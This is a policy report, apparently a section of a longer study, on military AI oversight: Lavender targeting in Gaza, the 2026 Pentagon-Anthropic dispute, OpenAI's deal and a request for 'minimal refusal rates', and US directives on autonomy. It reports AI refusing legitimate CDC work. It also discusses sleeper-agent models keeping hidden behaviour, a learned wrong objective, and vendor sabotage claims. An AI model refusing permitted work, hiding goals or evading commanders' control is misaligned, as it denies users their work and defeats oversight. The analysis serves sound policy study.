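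According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members from surveillance data and searched for them in everyone else. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked as suspected members and found that 90 percent were linked to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to act on Lavender's marks without examining the evidence for them. At its peak, Lavender had marked 37,000 people.

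One senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could not help a man whom Lavender had marked by mistake. He said one common mistake was to mark a militant's son or brother because the militant had given him his phone. Another source said the army treated mistakes "statistically". If the system was right often enough overall, officers could act without knowing whether it was right about a particular man.

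If the 10 percent error rate held for all 37,000, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The real number could be quite different because officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, which probably added mistakes. Israel did not attack everyone on the list, but the error rate also doesn't count people killed because they were near a target. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant.

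Another alleged fault resembles misalignment. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included data on civil defence workers in the training set. If so, Lavender learned to flag some government employees as well as fighters. A sample check using the same loose definition would have counted those employees as correctly identified.

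### What the Israeli military disputes

The Israeli military rejects much of this. In a statement printed in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. It says that analysts must independently verify each target and that commanders must assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. It also denies using any AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one.

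Some of this could be true alongside the officers' account, since the statement describes what the rules require and the officers describe what they did. The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military AI centre, who described a system that ranks people by their likeness to known militants. (He added that humans make the final decisions.)

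The figures of 90 percent, 20 seconds and 37,000 all depend on the unnamed officers, whose accounts are not fully consistent. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, but others dated the approval to rely on Lavender to about the end of that period, so it is unclear how many strikes followed the relaxed procedure. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds more interest in speed than in accuracy, but notes that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

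### "Test in Ukraine"

Ukraine complicates the contrast, because it lets foreign companies test weapons in a war where its own soldiers bear much of the risk. Brave1, the state-backed accelerator, launched "Test in Ukraine" in July 2025 for makers of drones, ground robots, electronic warfare equipment and AI. Companies can run their own trials or leave them to Brave1, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*, a government page. Ukrinform's *Ukraine invites foreign arms manufacturers to test their weapons* describes the simplest case, in which a company sends its product, gives some training online and waits for reports from Ukrainian forces. United24 Media reported that by May 2026 hundreds of companies had applied and dozens were running tests, some on the battlefield.

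The case for the program is that war reveals faults that peacetime trials miss. Patriot's clock error went unnoticed until crews used the system in a way its designers had not expected. Ukraine also sees new weapons early, and its soldiers can tell the makers what to change. The testing is less reckless than the program's name suggests, since companies need a permit and the first participant, the German manufacturer Diehl, tested its ground robot at a brigade's training ground.

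Sullivan's objection that Ukrainians suffer when the products fail is a fair criticism of the companies' incentives, since a manufacturer that risks little may send a product too early. But Ukrainian soldiers can complain about a drone that fails them and stop using it, while a family killed by a targeting error cannot report it. Combat is therefore a much better test of whether a drone can get through jamming than of whether its AI picked the right target.

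### Urgency and the type of system

Ukraine's program suggests that urgency alone can lead a state to accept unproven systems, whether their errors hurt its own side or others. Urgency could also explain much of what the Israeli officers describe. Hamas had killed around 1,200 people on 7 October 2023, and the officers said their superiors shouted at them for more targets. The United States was under less pressure when it restricted Patriot. By then Patriot had dealt with the nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas under its protection, and no more came. Under heavy missile fire, the Air Force might have tolerated some risk to its pilots.

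Urgency explains why Israel would use a system like Lavender better than it explains checking each name for only 20 seconds. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, which 100 analysts on 12-hour shifts could finish in just over five days. A proper investigation would take longer, and Israel might not have had 100 analysts to spare. But one officer who defended the practice said checking was worth an analyst's time only if the target was a senior commander. He was judging the target's importance to the army, not saying that analysts had no time to check.

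The two systems also allow different amounts of time for a decision. A Patriot crew has a minute or less to act, and hesitating can kill the people it protects. With Lavender, officers waited for a man on a list to go home. If decision time determined the amount of human review, Lavender should have received more than Patriot. Other differences do favour the rival explanation. Engineers could trace Patriot's failures to particular faults and try to fix them. But any system that scores people by probability will make some errors, so its users must decide how many to accept. The loss of an aircraft is also obvious and leads to an inquiry, whereas an army may never learn whom it killed in a house, and has less reason to find out when the dead are not its own.

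The best evidence that it matters who suffers the consequences comes from inside the Lavender account, where the system and the urgency were the same throughout. According to the officers, the army dropped unguided bombs on junior militants to save its expensive precision bombs. One of them said it would be "a shame to waste bombs" on the police officers whom Lavender marked when the threshold was low. Another said the mass strikes on junior militants ended mainly because the army feared running short of bombs for a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Other sources said American pressure was part of the reason. None of them said the army stopped because of the 10 percent error rate.

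## The Pentagon's dispute with AI companies over restrictions on use

The Pentagon gets its most capable AI models from companies that also sell to the public, and some of these companies restrict how their models can be used. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and moved its classified work to competitors. When Kennedy imposed code locks on nuclear weapons, the reluctance came from military officers, whereas in this dispute political leaders objected to a safeguard that the supplier wanted.

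### The January strategy memo

The two sides had been arguing since autumn 2025. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, made its position general policy. Its head, Pete Hegseth, signed a six-page strategy memo ordering an "AI-first" force. The memo set up seven projects, each due for a first demonstration within six months. One would develop AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another, GenAI.mil, would give all three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models.

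In his memo, Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks ...". He did not define alignment, and he may have meant imperfect agreement among Pentagon offices rather than AI with the wrong objectives. The sentence comes in a passage about how quickly projects deploy, and elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" to mean consistent with a policy.

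He also ordered the department to field the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers to treat this as a primary criterion when choosing a vendor. He told staff to eliminate "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation, certification and data sharing. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement not set by statute. In principle, that includes the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which is a policy.

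Hegseth's memo gave the under secretary for research and engineering, who also received the monthly reports on speed, the power to remove obstacles. It gave nobody a matching power to stop a deployment. SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, does nearly the reverse by letting an independent safety office delay a submarine.

Hegseth also banned models with ideological "tuning" that keeps them from giving objectively truthful answers, and he gave the Pentagon's AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. He ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" terms within 180 days, or by early July. These terms let the military use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the vendor's usage policy forbids it. LexBlog quotes a speech three days after the orders in which Hegseth promised not to employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

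### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had worked closely with the Pentagon before the dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. A Pentagon security agency spent 18 months vetting the company before clearing it for top-secret work. Anthropic's usage policy for the military already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

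In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on use. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary whom the January memo put in charge of the Barrier Removal Board.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on civil liberties grounds. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, and do this for the whole population. Amodei thought this was legal only because the law had not caught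 up with AI.

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered today's models too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, and said that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the models, but it had not accepted.

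In the emails, Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a concern closer to misalignment. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, not from a wish to second-guess military operations. That explains the limit on autonomous weapons better than the limit on mass surveillance, because more reliable models would answer Amodei's objection to the weapons but would make the surveillance more effective. Anthropic's case was not purely technical, since it also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

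### The Pentagon's case

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

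Michael later set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report from the AI lawsuit website Bot Mutiny, summarises them from a court opinion. Besides the refusal itself, Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding, and Amodei denied ever objecting to a particular operation.

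The government went further in a court filing, arguing that Anthropic might manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The filing and the ban on ideological tuning together amount to a claim that a vendor's values can interfere with a lawful order, whether the vendor writes them into a contract or trains them into a model.

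The concern is reasonable for anyone responsible for command and control. An officer in the middle of an operation needs to know that the planning software will keep working. There is also a good democratic argument that elected leaders, legislators and courts, rather than a company, should decide what the military may do. In Hegseth's view, Anthropic was in effect asking for the power to decide whether the military could use its AI.

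The facts gave this fear less support. Anthropic limited military use only by agreement. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of blocking a use that broke the agreement. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

### The designation and the strikes on Iran

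Amodei refused the ultimatum on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Less than a day later, Trump announced that the United States and Israel had carried out airstrikes on Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

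The American military apparently used Claude in those operations. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know, which is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its model.

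Using Claude to identify targets would not necessarily have broken either of Anthropic's limits, as long as people decided what to attack. But it does make the designation less credible, because a military that seriously feared sabotage would be unlikely to let the suspected saboteur's software help choose targets. However, Claude was already part of other contractors' systems, and commanders may have judged that removing it at the start of a war was more dangerous than keeping it. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

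The Pentagon also kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after the designation, and told the company that the two sides were "very close". By August it was discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos.

### Conflicting rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing military procurement during a war.

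In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had failed to show that the company met the narrower law's definition of a supply-chain risk. With the backdoor claim gone, the only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon no longer trusted it. Lin noted that the Pentagon could still choose another vendor.

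The appeals court reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. That 2018 law covers the risk that somebody may manipulate a product so that it fails to function. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that the manipulator's motive is irrelevant. Anthropic had no kill switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the Pentagon could not rely on old versions "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

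The majority's reasoning applies to every company that trains its own models. It is also hard to reconcile with the January memo. If each new version gives a vendor a chance to change how a model behaves, a cautious buyer would take longer to check it, but Hegseth wanted new versions in use within 30 days.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* dates the request to 13 October and still listed the case as open in mid-November. Anthropic thus appears to have entered December 2026 with one designation struck down and the other in force.

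Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying in September that about 90 percent of classified work had moved from Anthropic to other models. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute. CNAS had recommended using at least two independent developers to protect against misalignment, but Michael's reason was that any one developer might fall behind. The Pentagon therefore adopted a measure that could help with alignment, but did so mainly for performance.

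### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI accepted use of its technology for "all lawful purposes" but still announced three red lines. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely match the limits over which Anthropic had just lost its contracts.

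The main difference seems to be in the wording. The clauses OpenAI published bar the Pentagon from using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so they add little to existing restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* objects that a promise to obey the law does not rule out domestic mass surveillance, because the government considers some of it lawful. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so its restrictions would remain even if those laws and policies were later relaxed. But the published clauses specify a version only for the directive on autonomous weapons.

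On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language on surveillance to their agreement. It prohibits the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, the example Amodei had used. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

The Pentagon conceded more on surveillance than on weapons, although the adoption rule might suggest the reverse, since a faulty weapon can kill its own troops while surveillance harms outsiders. It probably did so because the surveillance concession restricted little that it wanted to do. According to OpenAI, the department regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it, and the agencies most likely to want it were outside the agreement. A firm limit on autonomous weapons could have blocked systems that the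 Pentagon expected to need.

OpenAI relies more on technology than on the contract. It keeps its models on cloud servers and runs its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers (programs that check whether a use crosses one of the company's red lines). Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also monitor the work. OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would have to carry the model on board. This argument is only partly convincing, because a model in a data centre could send targets to a drone as long as the radio link held.

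This arrangement gives OpenAI more practical power over the military's AI than Anthropic had. OpenAI can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the model. The monitoring in Claude Gov only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not read, and it could not interrupt anything. If Michael's main fear was that a vendor might alter the guardrails, the OpenAI deal should have worried him more. Hegseth seems instead to have refused to let a company claim the right to forbid something the government considered lawful. The appeals court similarly described the exclusion as the result of Anthropic refusing a contract term that the department considered essential.

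Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes Jeremy Lewin, a senior official, as saying that OpenAI and xAI accepted the same compromise that Anthropic had rejected. If he is right, Anthropic could have kept its contracts by accepting limits tied to existing law. But Amodei had objected that existing law allowed too much surveillance.

### Contract limits, refusals and alignment

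The dispute involves at least three kinds of restrictions on models, and each would affect an officer differently. Both sides often argued as if they were all the same.

| | Contract limit | Trained refusal | Alignment with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it exists | In the written agreement | In the model | In the model |
| An officer requests a use that the vendor prohibits | The model may comply, and the vendor can end the contract if it finds out | The model declines | The model does what the officer meant |
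| Who can change it | Both parties, by negotiation | Whoever trains the model | Whoever trains the model |
| The Pentagon's position in 2026 | No limits beyond existing law | As few refusals as possible | Testing is welcome, but speed comes first |

Anthropic's two limits were contract terms. Michael's fear that Claude might stop working in the middle of an operation was about refusals or remote interference, and removing the limits would have prevented neither. If Claude had learned in training to decline certain requests, it would still have declined them under "any lawful use" terms. Anthropic's contract could also have covered a model that never refused, in which case only the Pentagon's promise to comply would have prevented a prohibited use.

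Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons was partly about alignment with the operator, since a model that picks the wrong target harms the victim and also does not do what the commander intended. On this point, Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted much the same thing. OpenAI's contract requires rigorous testing to ensure that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems performs as intended. The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI also required the companies to forecast the risks of their future models, so that the department could avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies should not be judging the risks of their own products. The objection is fair, but the clauses show that Pentagon buyers asked about such risks before the dispute began.

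### The request for fewer refusals

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (September 2026) described a contract document that the news outlet had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. OpenAI was to test and refine products including "Mission Models" for national security, which the document defined as having "minimal refusal rates".

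OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the final contract contained this phrase. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. A separate page shows that OpenAI agreed to a contract amendment with the same number on 6 February. The section on Mission Models in the 27 February agreement has the same heading, but the government blacked out the text.

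There is little doubt that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, since OpenAI says the department proposed the phrase, but it is less clear which refusals it wanted to remove. Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. The department may instead have wanted to remove only refusals that obstruct legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission. Military staff who study enemy weapons or plan air defences could run into the same problem every day.

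Developers usually train models both to be steerable and to refuse some requests, but the argument from the chain of command supports only the first. Commanders have every reason to want steerability, a concern that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 would also take up. To them, refusing a lawful order looks like a failure of steerability. The concern for obedience that would lead a military to train for steerability therefore also leads it to remove refusals.

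Removing a model's refusals also removes a check on commanders. "Any lawful use" terms cover only lawful orders, but a model that hardly ever refuses will carry out unlawful ones too. Amodei argued that autonomous weapons lack the critical judgment of trained troops, and that judgment includes recognising orders they should refuse.

### Whether training can remove one without harming the other

Some refusals support the chain of command. A model that declines to release targeting data to someone without the right clearance is doing roughly what a permissive action link does when it blocks unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. A refusal rate doesn't distinguish these refusals from others. Suppose 9,900 requests come from authorized officers and 100 from an intruder using a stolen account. A model that obeys every request has a refusal rate of zero, while one that refuses only the intruder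 has a rate of 1 percent. A buyer who wanted the lowest rate would choose the model that obeys the intruder.

Claude Gov suggests that a developer can reduce refusals and still have a useful model. Apart from the dispute over restrictions on use, Anthropic says government customers gave only positive feedback about Claude's performance. But users who notice a refusal at once may never notice a side effect that appears only in rare circumstances.

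Rewarding a model for complying with requests it used to decline can have side effects. The developer intends the model to learn that these particular operators have the authority to ask, but the same examples would also fit a model that had learned to obey anyone, or one that had learned to ignore harm to people. The agent that ran to the right-hand edge instead of looking for the coin had made this kind of mistake. All three models behave identically as long as authorized officers make lawful requests. They differ when an intruder gives the orders, or when a plan could spare civilians without any military disadvantage and nobody has told the model to look for one.

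The training could also fail to remove a refusal completely. Anthropic's "sleeper agent" models kept their hidden behaviour through further safety training, and a refusal might disappear in tests but return in unfamiliar conditions. A model that stops without warning during an attack could be worse for a commander than one with a known refusal rule, which staff can plan around.

A military can avoid some of this by controlling access outside the model and leaving its general training alone. It could check each user's identity and clearance before a request reaches the model, and replace the vendor's filters with its own. The Pentagon would then decide what its officers could ask for, much as it controls the codes for its nuclear weapons. But any refusals trained into the model would remain. OpenAI says it will not supply models without safety training or remove key safeguards to improve performance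 on national security work.

If the Pentagon obtains models with fewer refusals, its interest in command control gives it good reason to test how they respond to unauthorized users, forged orders and unfamiliar situations, and to compare the results with the original model's. It would have to repeat those tests for every new version. Under Hegseth's memo, it would have 30 days to do so, and the offices involved would report monthly on how fast they were deploying.

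## American orders for AI that stays under command

American leaders have ordered several times that military AI stay under its commanders' control, mostly without outsiders forcing them to. The oldest order is a 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, and the broadest is a memorandum that President Trump issued on 5 June 2026. Like Kennedy's order on code locks, both came from political leaders, so their effect depends on whether anyone makes the services comply.

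### Directive 3000.09

Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, according to Breaking Defense, a trade publication. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the directive was meant to minimize failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that commanders did not intend to target. No treaty, court or customer required it. Human Rights Watch published its call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons two days earlier, too late to shape the text. Civilian officials in the Pentagon seem to have wanted the rules for their own reasons.

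The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both kinds must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force.

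*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on Congress's annual defence bill, quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that that phrase does not require manual control. A person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate by itself. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, a Washington news site, in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which describes weapons that need no operator after activation and sets out how to get them approved.

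Several of the directive's requirements amount to steerability. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions off, and designers must protect the system against tampering. Testers must try the system under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", and test again when the software changes. Before the weapon enters service, its developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

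Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. A military service therefore cannot approve a weapon on its own. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires new approval.

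The directive has wide exemptions. Human-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles do not need the senior review, so Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt from it, though the testing rules would still apply. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons, so it might not cover software like Lavender, which proposes people as targets but does not carry out attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

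Outsiders cannot tell how well the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it. Congress has since required annual reports on approvals and waivers through 2029. A December 2025 law also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of each waiver and explain the reason in unclassified form.

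The directive accepts some risk. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which doesn't require forces to stop attacking altogether. This is the trade-off in the adoption rule, and the department itself decides how much risk is acceptable. The directive's list of causes of failure includes human error, coding mistakes, jamming and decoys, but not a system that has learned the wrong objective. The list is open-ended, though, and an attack by a misaligned weapon would certainly count as unintended. Testers would have to stop such a weapon, but the directive gives them no method for recognising one that behaves well in tests.

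Some of the resistance came from inside the department, where, according to Lawfare, some leaders treated the senior review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. When the directive's ten-year term ended in 2022, officials rewrote it mainly to clear up such misunderstandings. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and pointed out that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

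### The memorandum of June 2026

Trump's memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers all AI in national security agencies, including cyber tools and office software. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. Agencies must ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the text defines each word:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
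- Robustness is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

The definition of steerability goes beyond following instructions and comes close to what researchers mean by alignment. The agent that ran past the coin was reliable on familiar courses, but its trainers had not steered it towards the objective they intended. Under the memorandum, agencies must also prioritize research on all four qualities, subject to available funds. The president ordered something very like alignment for the whole national security establishment five months after Hegseth had told the Pentagon to accept the risks of imperfect alignment.

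A fourth part of the policy, accountability, applies to people rather than software. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for ensuring that AI is not used for unlawful surveillance or to embed ideological bias. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC dismisses the references to civil liberties as lip service.

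The Anthropic dispute probably explains much of the interest in control. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law permits. Michael had raised the same concern about Anthropic, though the rule seems to apply at least as much to OpenAI.

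A rule written to restrain vendors may also help with misalignment. If a vendor needs approval for each material change, testers have a fixed model to examine and can compare the next version with it. But the memorandum also requires agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", which leaves little time for such comparisons.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Trump's policy brings testing of leading models inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract. Under Biden, a civilian standards body tested the models with the companies' voluntary cooperation. A contract term is easier to enforce than a voluntary arrangement, but the agencies that want the models will now judge them. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal said that the executive branch can waive or quietly revise Pentagon directives without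 asking Congress, and the memorandum does not specify who will provide the "rigorous oversight" it promises.

### The overdue revision

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 so that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have finished one and kept it private, since a classified annex to the memorandum was due on the same day. An earlier law requires officials to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so some members of Congress may know more than the public.

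The order worried Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, because it also called for removing barriers to rapid deployment. In a June letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) first asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire against American troops. Losses like these, which the Pentagon would bear itself, are the most likely to persuade it. Gallego also warned that an incident could lead other countries to restrict American bases or overflights, and that an enemy might deliberately provoke such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that he was concerned about civilian deaths too.

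Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys, but he wanted Congress to guarantee in law that humans make the decision to use force. The earlier cases would suggest roughly this division. A military has its own reasons to want a weapon that works, but less reason to keep a human decision that slows the weapon down. He may still trust the military too much on misalignment.

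Meanwhile, the Pentagon has pressed ahead with the weapons. For fiscal year 2027 it requested $55 billion for one group working on autonomous systems, compared with $225 million the year before. Joni Ernst, a Republican senator, warned at a hearing that the department's policy was lagging behind (Army Times, 2026). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would unite the military's scattered drone efforts under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is supposed to begin work by October 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and at scale. The milestones Vincent lists cover career fields, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

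### What Congress required

The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains three sections that are directly relevant to alignment. For the Pentagon, Congress is a source of outside pressure, though it is still part of the state.

The most practical order is the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). It requires a team from across the Pentagon to develop a standard assessment for AI models, including performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The Pentagon must then apply it to every major AI system. Congress set no minimum score and did not mention hidden objectives. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) nevertheless connects the act's AI provisions to misalignment, which Apollo, a safety lab, thinks could lead to a loss of control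 over military systems.

The chief digital and AI officer, whose office also promotes the use of AI, leads the team. The team's named members include the officials in charge of buying weapons for each service, but not the Pentagon's operational test office, although Hegseth may add other offices. Congress told the team both to evaluate models and to enable their "rapid development or procurement", and these two jobs may conflict. Nothing in the section lets the team stop a deployment.

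Basumallik and colleagues point out another weakness. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still in research or testing do not count. A powerful planning or cyber model with 40 users could avoid the required assessment. The rule makes sense for managing thousands of ordinary programs, but the number of users is a poor measure of how much damage a misaligned model could do.

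The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) created a committee of senior officials, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to prepare for systems that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence. The committee must propose guardrails that keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical", and assess how humans could override advanced AI. This is probably the closest American law comes to ordering the military to think about losing control of a highly capable system.

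The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. The law required Hegseth to set it up by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found that there was still no public sign of it at the end of June. Hegseth had no duty to announce it, so this does not prove delay. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing in March, and his suggestions focused on competition with China. The committee's public report, due at the end of January 2027, should show whether its members took the work seriously.

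| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Create the senior committee on advanced AI | 1 April 2026 |
| Create the model assessment team | 1 June 2026 |
| Revise Directive 3000.09 | 3 September 2026 |
| Submit standard testing methods under Trump's memorandum | 3 October 2026 |
| Publish the senior committee's report | 31 January 2027 |
| Finish the model assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
| Assess all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

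The framework will arrive almost 17 months after Hegseth ordered new models into use within 30 days of release. The Pentagon could adopt several generations of models, and retire some of them, before it has to assess any by a common standard.

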